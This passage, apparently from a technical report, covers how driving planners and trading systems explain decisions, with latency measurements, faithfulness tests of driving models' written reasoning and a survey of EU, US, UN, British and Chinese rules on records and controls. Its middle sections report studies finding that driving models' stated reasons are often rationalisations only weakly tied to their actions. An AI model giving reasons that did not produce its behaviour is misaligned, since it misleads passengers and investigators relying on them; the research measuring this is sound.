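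Each rule has a cost that stays near zero while the path obeys the rule and grows as the violation gets worse. For collisions, the required distance to another road user, in metres, is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = 0.5 + 0.8\,c + \frac{c^2}{8}$$

where $c$ is the speed in metres per second at which the two are approaching each other. If the actual gap falls short by $z$ metres, the cost is approximately $\max(0,\, z/0.5)^2$. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the required distance is 5.7 m. A gap of 5.2 m then costs about 1, a gap of 4.7 m costs about 4, and a gap of 8 m costs almost nothing.

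Ye and colleagues first add these costs to the planner's training loss, so that it learns to avoid violations. They then freeze the planner and use the gradients of the costs as a teacher. For a finished path with coordinates $X_1, \dots, X_D$, the pressure of rule $i$ is the typical size of its gradient:

$$g_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{n=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial X_n}\right)^2}$$

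$J_i$ is the cost of the rule over the whole path. In the example, shrinking the gap from 5.2 to 4.7 m doubles the gradient from 4 to 8 per metre, so the collision pressure rises. To make the six pressures comparable, Ye and colleagues divide each one by a scale estimated for its rule from the training data. They then apply a logarithm to dampen rare extreme values.

Computing exact pressures requires repeated backward passes, so Ye and colleagues train a head, a small network attached to the planner, to predict them. The head takes the planner's internal values, the finished path and the encoded scene as input, and it does not change the path. It is a trained explainer, but it saves time by reusing work the planner has already done.

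| Computation on an RTX 4080 GPU | Average time |
|---|---|
| Path only | 251 ms |
| Path and predicted pressures | 246 ms |
| Path and exact pressures | 465 ms |
| Predicted pressures alone, from stored planner states | 8.18 ms |
| Exact pressures alone, from stored planner states | 62.51 ms |

The head adds about 8 ms of work, so it cannot actually have made planning faster, and the variation between runs must have been larger than 8 ms. The exact method added 214 ms to live planning, far more than the 62.51 ms it took on stored states, so the stand-alone comparison understates how much time the head saves. But however fast the explanation is, the planner itself takes two and a half times as long as a 100 ms frame.

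The head matched its teacher only moderately well. Across three sets of simulated drives, it picked the same top rule as the teacher in 70.6% to 71.9% of frames, and the average rank correlation between predicted and exact pressures was 0.54 to 0.57. If one rule dominates most frames, a head that always picked that rule could also score well, so the agreement on the top rule may overstate how closely the head matches the teacher.

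Ye and colleagues also checked whether high pressures preceded real violations in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.18 to 0.21 for the head and 0.20 to 0.24 for the exact gradients. In one set of drives, the tenth of frames with the highest predicted collision pressure were followed by a collision within two seconds 1.6 times as often as the average frame. The predicted pressure is therefore a better guide to collisions than chance, but too weak to use for triggering the brakes.

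### What rule pressures leave out

A pressure measures how much a small change to the finished path would reduce a cost, which does not explain why the network chose that path. Suppose the planner detects a pedestrian, brakes early and keeps a safe distance. The collision cost and its gradient are then both close to zero, so the collision pressure is lowest when the planner has responded best. A passenger could not use that pressure to find out why the car braked.

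The collision score also combines all road users into one number, so a reader cannot tell which pedestrian or van raised it. Traffic lights have no score. When the car stops at a red light, the progress score is the most likely to rise, because the car is no longer advancing along its route.

The planner doesn't use the rule costs after training. It may have learned the rules themselves or only behavior that usually satisfies them, and the pressures would look the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues plan to test this by intervening on the planner. The training did change how it drove. On the hardest drives, the collision score improved from 87.0 to 92.1 out of 100, while on another set the overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4 because the car made less progress.

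### Writing a sentence between plans

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token normally takes another forward pass. GridDriver, the driving planner of Winter and colleagues, produces a plan in 32.7 ms and the first token 0.1 ms later, because both come from the same pass. Each further token takes about 12 ms, and an average sentence has ten tokens, so writing a whole sentence at once would delay the next plan.

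The system avoids this by alternating between planning and writing the explanation. It computes the plan for a frame, adds a few tokens to the sentence, then plans for the next frame before it continues writing. It stores the intermediate results for the earlier words, so it does not have to process them again. A sentence about one frame is complete two frames later and carries the earlier frame's timestamp, which links it to the right plan in the log.

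GridDriver also shows 18 icons, such as those for yielding or following another vehicle. Small classifiers select the icons using the same internal values that the path is computed from, without generating text. The icons are therefore ready at the same time as the plan and suit urgent messages better than a sentence does.

An independent reviewer compared the model's sentences with the camera images for 200 frames and found 80% of them fully correct. This check measures whether a sentence fits the scene, which is easier than identifying the cause of a manoeuvre. In one failure, the car slowed near a dead end at a construction site, and the sentence gave a moving vehicle as the reason although the cars nearby were parked. Winter and colleagues suspect that the model learns to describe actions that suit a scene instead of finding their causes. The training sentences came from rule-based templates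 applied to recorded drives, so they could not contain the causes of the network's own decisions.

Generating sentences takes far too long for the fastest trading, where a single 12 ms token would take 6,000 times as long as a 2-microsecond forecast. Slower strategies do use language models. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) note that agents built on these models write out their reasons for a trade, and that keeping those reasons faithful to what the agent executes requires structured decision logs and well-defined input data.

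### Deciding first or reasoning first

A language model can also write its reasons before it decides. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, compared the two orders at the carmaker Li Auto. One of their tasks was to choose a direction in an underground car park from signs and floor markings. The decision took 3 tokens and the reasoning 130 on average. A model that decides first can stop after 3 tokens, whereas one that reasons first has to write 133 before the car can act:

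$$\frac{130 + 3}{3} \approx 44$$

Lin and colleagues calculated this 44-fold difference from token counts rather than timing it. The difference disappears if the model that decides first must also finish its explanation before the car moves. The ratio also excludes image-processing time. At GridDriver's speeds, 3 tokens would take 57 ms and 133 tokens 1.6 seconds, a ratio of 28. A path needs more tokens than a turn command, which would narrow the gap further.

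Deciding first was also slightly more accurate. The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed and wrong commands into one number out of 100.

| Training and output | F1 score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49 |
| Reasoning, then decision | 72.14 |
| Shorter, better-organised reasoning, then decision | 73.85 |
| Decision, then reasoning | 74.50 |

The models in this table were trained differently, so a fairer test used one model that had learned both to decide first and to reason first. It scored 74.04 when it decided first and 71.71 when it reasoned first. Reasoning first helped a weaker model, raising its score from 63.73 to 68.89. Lin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps capable models most during training, when it improves what they learn from the images.

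In *Factor Drive*, Huang, She and colleagues (2026) let the model choose which reasoning steps a scene requires before deciding, such as analysing the road layout, predicting what a pedestrian will do or comparing two possible actions. A decision took 3.46 seconds on average on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, and a car at 50 km/h travels 48 m in that time. The plan covers only four seconds, so just over half a second of it remains by the time it is ready.

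FactorDrive scored 91.0 on a planning benchmark where GridDriver scored 87.9, but it took about 100 times as long and had extra reinforcement learning. Without that training, it scored 88.4. In a separate comparison, adding the reasoning lowered the rate of predicted collisions within three seconds from 0.24% to 0.20%, a difference of about two frames out of the 4,669 tested. The average path error rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.29 m. So far, there is little evidence here that the reasoning is worth the delay, although Huang and colleagues expect quantization to shorten the delay.

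Some developers keep the reasoning inside the network as numbers because written reasoning is too slow for driving. Passengers would then have no explanation to read. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, raises the question of how to verify that this approach keeps the benefits of written reasoning.

### Do the stated reasons affect the driving?

An explanation written after the decision cannot have caused it. It may still be accurate, because the model produces both from the same internal values, but it may also be a rationalisation, a reason that fits the action but did not produce it. An explanation written before the decision could have influenced it, but may not have. Researchers test whether it did by changing the text and checking whether the decision changes.

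When Lin and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed text that always concluded "turn right", the F1 score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. In another test, they kept the model's description of the scene and swapped only the words for directions, and the score fell to 16.80. They take this as proof that the model's decision follows from the conclusion of its reasoning and is not merely copied from the text. But the swapped words included the decision, which the model could have copied. One altered text cited a sign for a left turn and then concluded that the car should turn right. If the model's decisions matched such texts, they depended far more on the stated conclusion than on the stated reason.

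Wrong reasoning affected paths much less. When the model had to plot a path, the fixed text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 m.

Winter and colleagues ran similar tests on GridDriver, using a mode in which the sentence comes before the plan. They measured how much an inserted text lengthened or shortened the next three seconds of the path. These are the results for the version that also receives the car's speed and motion directly:

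| Inserted text | Situation | Change in path length |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning | Moving, pedestrian present | −0.46 m |
| Pedestrian warning | Moving, no pedestrian | −0.49 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Waiting, road free | +0.64 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Waiting, road blocked | +0.55 m |
| Generic sentence | Waiting | +0.96 m |

The text influenced the plan, but whether it was true made almost no difference. A generic sentence moved a waiting car further than a sentence stating that the road was clear, perhaps because sentences in the training data often came just before the car set off. The effects were also small, since a car at 30 km/h covers 25 m in three seconds, so the pedestrian warning shortened the path by about 2%. On the research vehicle, the sentence comes after the plan, so these tests do not show whether the sentences passengers saw were faithful.

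In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models that write their reasoning before producing a path. They measured how far the path moved when the meaning of the reasoning changed, then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because any change of wording can slightly disturb a network. If reversing a sentence's meaning moved the path by 0.4 m and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 m, only 0.1 m would count as an effect of meaning. Changing the meaning had a small effect on the path compared with blanking the cameras.

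They also edited the camera images to remove the objects given as reasons in the model's explanations. If the stated reason for slowing is a truck, removing the truck should change both the explanation and the path. They conclude from all these tests that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between reasoning and driving path. Its tests gave driving models contradictory reasoning for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths whenever they had camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. In Alpamayo 1.5, which Manalu and colleagues also tested, the text had no measurable influence.

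*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports contrary evidence on the same model. In a benchmark called VLADriveBench, reasoning did shape Alpamayo 1.5's actions in a driving simulator, but another model, ORION, acted independently of its reasoning. Differences in method may explain the conflict. VLADriveBench looks at whether the car speeds up, slows down or holds its speed, and in a simulator slight changes to each plan can add up over many frames. ORION's result is less surprising, because its path generator receives a special planning signal instead of the written text.

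Together, these results suggest that text matters most when the decision is a word the reasoning has already stated, and less when a path generator can also use images and recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a similar pattern in training. Models planned about as well without written reasoning, but their performance collapsed without the text inputs that supplied prior information about the drive.

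#### Training for consistent reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. An annotator compared 200 pairs of outputs from two versions of Alpamayo, one of which had extra reinforcement learning. The version with extra training often planned better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

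They then trained a planner with a critic, a second model that rewards consistency. The critic checks whether the description fits the scene, the justification follows from the description, the manoeuvre follows from the justification, and the path matches both the manoeuvre and the justification. By their measure, this improved faithfulness by 4% over training that rewarded only agreement between reasoning and action. The planner also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare, artificially edited scenes.

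Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must pass all these checks, but they acknowledge that an unfaithful model can also pass by computing the path separately and writing an explanation consistent with it. These checks can still expose obvious contradictions, such as a sentence about stopping attached to a path that accelerates.

### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against relying on explanations of opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). An explanation that completely matched a model's calculations could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, such as one in ten if it agrees with the model 90% of the time. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or points systems.

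The argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the model, such as LIME's. Exact Shapley values divide a single output among the input features, so they can be correct while leaving most of the model undescribed. Rudin also objects to such gaps, because an explanation can omit so much that it is useless.

Readable models also have an advantage in speed. Many of them are additive:

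$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Each $f$ is a curve or a table for one feature, and $b$ is a constant. A fraud model with 29 features looks up 29 numbers and adds them. Those numbers are also the explanation, so the system only has to save them, and it can do that after it acts.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate on tables of meaningful features, such as income or payment history. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin accepts that finding it can take more computing and expertise.

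Credit scoring supports Rudin's view. In 2018 FICO, an American credit-scoring company, ran a competition to explain opaque models of credit risk. Chen, Lin and colleagues, including Rudin, submitted a readable model instead. Their model, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), groups the features into a few partial scores and combines those into an overall risk. It was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with. This was a favourable case, though, because lenders have spent decades choosing and refining such features.

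Simple models can be worse at forecasting share returns. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) predicted the monthly returns of American shares in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*. On new data, the best neural network explained 0.40% of the variation, boosted trees 0.34% and an additive model with a curve for each feature 0.19%. Differences this small are valuable in trading, and Gu and colleagues attribute them to interactions between features, which an additive model leaves out. But a strategy that trades once a month does not need a readable model to meet a deadline.

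The fastest trading systems already use small models because of their deadlines, but a small model is not necessarily readable. An LSTM mixes each new price with values carried over from earlier steps, and a model made of 100 trees, each with 64 leaves, has 6,400 leaves to inspect.

In driving, the reply to Rudin is strongest for cameras, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody has a short list of rules for recognising a pedestrian. Planning is different because its inputs can be positions and speeds. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues built a rule-based planner that simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the one with the best score. It scored about 92 out of 100 on the simulated drives where Ye and colleagues' planner scored 81.4. The test conditions favour the rule-based planner, because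 the simulator supplies the exact positions of other road users and the benchmark rewards much the same qualities that the planner optimises.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses rule-based planners to train a neural network. Each planner records its active constraints, the candidate paths, their scores and its final choice, and software turns this record into text. The training sentences therefore describe what produced the training paths. The network could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so the sentences it generates need the same tests as any other model's. A car that ran the rule-based planner itself would avoid this doubt about its planning, but it would still depend on a neural network to detect pedestrians.

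## What the law requires of driving and trading systems

Whether a firm needs any of these methods depends partly on the law. A rule can require a firm to explain its decisions, keep records of them, or run controls that block dangerous ones. European, American, British and Chinese rules for driving and trading mostly require records and controls. When they require an explanation, it is usually of how the system works in general, so the firm can prepare it before the system makes any decisions.

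### Explaining trading algorithms to supervisors

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* on 26 February 2026 for trading firms and their national supervisors. This guidance is the closest EU trading law comes to requiring explanations. It says that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms are responsible for being able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing is not binding, and nobody has to justify departing from it.

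ESMA bases this passage on RTS 6, a binding set of technical rules set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 19.7.2016* (2016). Article 2 requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. The article does not mention AI. ESMA extends the requirement from understanding to explainability, which is reasonable because staff can hardly understand an algorithm that nobody can explain to them.

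But a general understanding concerns the model rather than each order. Compliance staff need to know, for example, which inputs the model uses and how it behaves when prices fall sharply. A firm could find this out by testing the model and averaging the attributions for thousands of past forecasts, overnight if necessary. ESMA sets no time limit for explaining an order and names no explanation method or test of faithfulness.

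The only regular deadline is in Article 9, which requires a firm's risk managers to review its algorithms once a year and write a validation report that senior management must approve. ESMA wants national authorities to check how firms take AI into account in this review.

Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt them to consider retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a firm retrains its model every week, the model can change so much between reviews that the explanation compliance staff heard at one review may be wrong by the next.

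These rules apply even when a person approves every order, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if software sets an order's timing, price or quantity. They do not cover software that only suggests an investment, unless an algorithm then executes the order. A firm that buys its algorithm from a vendor is still responsible for it. The firm must understand the product well enough to oversee it, and its contract should secure the necessary information. Buying from a vendor could also limit the choice of explainer, because if the vendor keeps the model's weights secret, the firm cannot use gradient methods and has to rely on sampling.

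### Blocking an order without explaining it

A firm can stop a dangerous order without knowing why the model placed it. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires firms to check every order against preset limits before it reaches the market. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits cap the value of an order, its volume and the number of messages a firm can send. A throttle switches the system off once a strategy has run a preset number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

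Suppose a share trades at €50 and the firm's collar allows prices within 5% of that. The software accepts any price from €47.50 to €52.50. The check takes only two comparisons, so it can run in line even in very fast trading. But if a corrupted price leads the model to buy 200 shares at €50.10, the order passes because nothing about it looks unusual. If the model keeps repeating the order and the throttle allows 100 runs, the firm will spend about €1 million before the strategy stops.

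ESMA began examining these controls after a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. A joint review with national authorities in 2024 found that most firms had them, but their methods differed and were not always robust. The new briefing therefore distinguishes two kinds of limit. Firms must have hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold.

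Firms that split a large order into pieces must apply the limits to the whole order as well as to each piece. Otherwise, with a limit of €10,000, a hundred pieces of €9,000 would each pass, although they total €900,000. ESMA also tells firms to consider the risks of signals from neural networks and other advanced AI when they set their limits. It treats an unpredictable model partly as a reason for better limits, which work even if no one can explain the model.

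The table shows the main duties in RTS 6 that have a time attached.

| Duty | Type | When |
|---|---|---|
| Check orders against price, value, volume and message limits | Control | Before the order reaches the market |
| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders | Control | Immediately, in an emergency |
| Record each order (high-frequency firms) | Record | Immediately after sending it |
| Alert staff to unexpected trading by an algorithm | Control | Within five seconds |
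| Alert staff to possible market manipulation | Control | By the start of the next trading day, or by its end if people do part of the work |
| Review and validate the algorithms | Review | Once a year |

The five seconds allowed for an alert is about 2.5 million times as long as the fastest audited systems take to make a forecast. A firm that uses boosted trees could easily attach a TreeShap attribution to every alert in that time, but RTS 6 does not require one. The alert only has to notify staff that an algorithm is doing something unexpected.

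An explanation could be more useful after a control has stopped trading. Someone must decide whether to switch a throttled strategy back on. A firm may also want to send an order that its own limits have blocked. Article 15 allows this only in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers verify the request and a designated person authorises it. In both cases the system is already waiting for a person, so an explainer that needs half a minute would add little delay.

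EU rules set limits in milliseconds for delivering market data. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) cover the consolidated tape, a single feed that combines market data from many trading venues. Data on shares must reach the tape's operator in under 50 ms, and data on bonds in under 500 ms. Regulators could set a similar limit for explanations but have not.

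### Order records and clocks

High-frequency firms must keep their order records for five years. All firms that trade by algorithm must be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, responsible for an order. They must also log each material change to their trading software, recording when it was made, what it changed, and who made and approved it. Trading venues must also keep records under RTS 24, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), including a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

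An investigator can use these records to find the right algorithm, but the records do not have to include an attribution or the market data that the model received. Article 13 of RTS 6 requires surveillance software that can "replay" orders and transactions, but this means reviewing the sequence of orders for manipulation, not rerunning the model on its original input.

The value of a record also depends on how accurate the clock is. Until March 2026, the accuracy rules were in RTS 25, which allowed the clocks of high-frequency firms to differ from Coordinated Universal Time by up to 100 microseconds. If one firm's clock was 100 microseconds fast and another's was 100 microseconds slow, their timestamps for the same moment differed by 200 microseconds. A model that needs 2 microseconds per forecast could make 100 forecasts in that time, so the timestamps could not always show which firm had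 reacted first.

A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* reports that RTS 25 is repealed from 2 March 2026. Its replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 12.6.2025* (2025), still requires accuracy suited to the type of trading. Firms should also be able to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply a timestamp. This matters for fast models because they can make several forecasts between a timestamp applied when the data arrives and one applied when the order leaves.

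### The US market access rule

American law also requires checks before an order reaches the exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to their customers. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or similarity to earlier orders suggests a mistake.

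The broker must control these checks itself and cannot simply rely on a customer's software. RTS 6 has a similar requirement for firms that give clients electronic access to a market. Under the American rule, the broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule does not require anyone to explain an order or the model that produced it.

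### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logs and explanations of decisions for systems it classifies as high-risk. These duties do not apply directly to trading algorithms, type-approved cars or payment-fraud detectors.

Articles 12 and 13 apply to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it operates. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output. The instructions must describe any technical features that help explain an output. Neither article requires an attribution for every output or sets a deadline for providing one.

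Article 86 of the Act lets a person obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only after a decision has been made, and the article sets no deadline for the explanation.

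#### Why trading, payments and cars fall outside

ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. The Act's transparency rules may apply if a trading system interacts directly with people. These rules make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, but do not require reasons for a trade.

Annex III includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A customer whose payment the bank has blocked may still have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. If software alone made a decision with significant effects, the customer can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank normally has one month to reply, about 13 million times the 200 ms that Abolfadl allowed for a decision on an instant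 payment, so even the slowest explainer could finish in time. Anti-money-laundering law can limit what the bank may disclose.

An authority must approve each car model before a manufacturer can sell it in the EU, and the laws on this approval are listed in Section B of Annex I of the Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. Articles 12, 13 and 86 do not apply.

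Logging and transparency duties could still apply to cars through vehicle law. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 12 and 13. The Commission has no deadline for writing such rules for cars, whereas the 2026 regulation requires it to adopt rules for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

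The same regulation defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A monitor that uses attributions to reject braking commands would probably qualify, because a wrong rejection could cause a crash, but a screen that explains a lane change to passengers probably would not.

#### The new dates

The 2026 regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the main delay to missing technical standards, without which companies could not easily show that they complied.

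| Provisions | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Instruction to consider the Act in new vehicle rules | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

Articles 12 and 13 therefore do not bind anyone yet. The right in Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But that right depends on the high-risk classification, and the classification rules do not apply to Annex III until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

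### What automated vehicles must record

The most detailed international rule is UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. Every car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

The DSSAD records changes in who is driving and a few serious events:

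- the system's activation and deactivation;
- a request for the driver to take over;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safe stop;
- a detected collision;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry has a date, a time and, where appropriate, a reason. The reason is a short category, which can show, for instance, that the system switched off because the driver braked, or that it asked the driver to take over because of a fault. These categories are the closest the regulation comes to explaining individual decisions. They are also likely to be faithful, because the control software can record the condition that triggered the change. But they do not show why a neural network detected a pedestrian. If the car brakes hard for a shadow, the DSSAD has to record an emergency manoeuvre, but not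 what the network classified the shadow as.

The timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second either way. At ten frames a second, an entry could refer to any of about 20 camera frames. This is precise enough to show whether the driver or the system was in control, but too coarse to identify the frame that triggered the braking.

Under Regulation 157, a system that asks the driver to take over and gets no response must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. The request must be clear, but the system does not have to give the reason for it.

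Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must give the approval authority a simple explanation of the system's functions and control strategies, together with its safety concept. This resembles the general understanding that RTS 6 requires of compliance staff.

#### The newer UN rules

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of automation. In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving systems in general and sent them to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts vehicle rules, for a vote in June. If adopted then, the rules would not apply before about January 2027, because new UN regulations take at least six months to come into force.

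The draft adds duties that cover the whole life of a system. A manufacturer would need an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. It would also have to monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety problems, and the vehicles would have to record data. A safety case could include attributions, for example to show that a detector relies on a pedestrian's shape rather than the background. Even so, it would justify the system as a whole without explaining why a particular car braked on a given occasion.

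#### National and EU rules

The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars, automated or not, since July 2024. These store a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 also requires fully automated vehicles to record a list of events. The list resembles the DSSAD list but adds communication with a remote operator, because such a vehicle may have no driver to take over.

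In the United States, federal law has no equivalent of the DSSAD. Instead, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. As amended in June 2025, the order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. The report includes a written account of the crash, but not an analysis of the model's decision.

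California law goes further by requiring an autonomous vehicle to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the data must remain available for three years. At ten frames a second, that is 300 frames per camera, or about 1.9 GB of uncompressed full-HD images. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to preserving a driving model's input, though it does not require the vehicle to produce an explanation from those images.

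Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most details to later regulations, which can require companies to collect and share data. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to improve safety, not to assign blame. Companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information or give false information.

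China's mandatory standard for recorders, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new types of vehicle since 1 January 2026. It covers cars that can drive themselves under at least some conditions. The recorder must store information about the vehicle, the automated system, the surroundings and the driver. The standard requires a broader record of events than Regulation 157 does, but it does not require computing an attribution.

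### Whether the law should require more

None of these rules requires a system to explain an individual decision before acting on it. Some researchers want the law to require more, though not necessarily an explanation before the system acts.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that all robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. They argue that investigators need this to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust such machines without it. The recorder would store much more than the DSSAD's list of events, but Winfield and Jirotka are asking for better records, and the explanations could still be produced later.

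The voluntary standard IEEE 7001, which Winfield helped to develop, comes closer to calling for explanations in real time. It defines levels of transparency for different groups of people. One level for users specifies a function that briefly and immediately explains what the system has just done. For example, a passenger could press a button after a sudden stop to use it. The explanation still comes afterward, without delaying the action.

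Critics often reply that a duty to explain may not give people what they need. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale (2017) make this case about European privacy law in *Slave to the Algorithm?*. They doubt that the explanations computer scientists can produce would match what the law means by meaningful information. They also warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right to information but little practical help. They see more promise in duties such as assessing risks before a system is used.

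Measurements of explainers strengthen this reply where the deadline is short. Requiring an explanation before each order would effectively ban the fastest trading. In a car, a Grad-CAM heatmap could be ready in time but might not be faithful to the model. A law that set a deadline but required no test of faithfulness would push manufacturers towards the quickest heatmap, whether or not it was faithful.

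The reply is much weaker against demands for better records. Saving a camera frame and the model's version number takes far less computation than explaining the frame, and it lets investigators choose a slower, more faithful explanation method later. The main drawbacks are the storage needed and the loss of privacy for other people on the road, whom the cameras also film.

There is also a case for telling drivers and passengers more while they can still act. A rule could require cars to display the speed limit they have detected, which would have exposed the misread sign in the McAfee test. The car would not need an explainer for this, because it has already computed the number.

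## Reconstructing a decision after a crash or market disruption

An investigator who starts work after a crash can use explainers that are far too slow to run while driving. Eight cameras at ten frames a second produce 2,400 images in the last 30 seconds before an impact. D-RISE took 99 seconds per image in the *ODExAI* tests, so a single GPU could explain one detection in every image in less than three days. The official investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 took 20 months. The investigator is limited by what was recorded, because an explainer has to run the same model on the same input.

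### What replay needs

Replay means running the recorded input through the recorded model again. If the new output matches the logged one, the investigator can alter the input, compare several explainers and read the network's internal values. To reproduce the logged output, the investigator needs everything that influenced it.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data or market messages, with arrival times | A compressed copy may differ from what the model received |
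| The model file, in the precision that ran | A full-precision copy may rely on different features |
| Preprocessing code and sensor calibration | Cropping, scaling and alignment determine what reaches the network |
| Internal state from earlier frames or market updates | The same frame can lead to a different decision after a different history |
| Random seeds | A diffusion planner, for example, starts from random noise |
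| Software libraries, drivers and type of chip | They determine the order and precision of the calculations |
| Settings and ordinary code around the model | A fixed rule may override or delay what the model proposes |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, recorded some of these details for the Tempe car. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the software version, 2018.071.3p1, and the date of the last sensor calibration, five days before the crash.

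It is easy to forget to save a model's internal state along with its inputs. Suppose a trading firm's LSTM carries 1,000 values over from one market update to the next, receives 100,000 updates a second and takes 2 microseconds to process each one. If the firm saves only the updates, an investigator may have to replay the whole day to reproduce one forecast. Saving the 1,000 values once a second adds 4 kilobytes of data a second. The investigator can then reproduce any forecast by replaying at most 100,000 updates, which takes 0.2 seconds.

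### Saving the images or saving the heatmap

Raw images take up most of the space. Suppose a car has eight cameras of 2 megapixels each, running at ten frames a second. A common video format needs 1.5 bytes per pixel, because it stores brightness for every pixel but colour only once for every four. The cameras then produce

$$8 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 240{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes per second}$$

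At 240 MB a second, 30 seconds of recording takes 7.2 GB and a full hour would take 864 GB. The car can hold the last 30 seconds in a loop that overwrites the oldest frame, and lock the loop when it detects a collision.

A heatmap of 7 by 7 cells, at one byte per cell, takes 49 bytes per camera. Heatmaps for all eight cameras take 392 bytes per frame, about 61,000 times less than the images. Thirty seconds of heatmaps would fit in 118 kilobytes.

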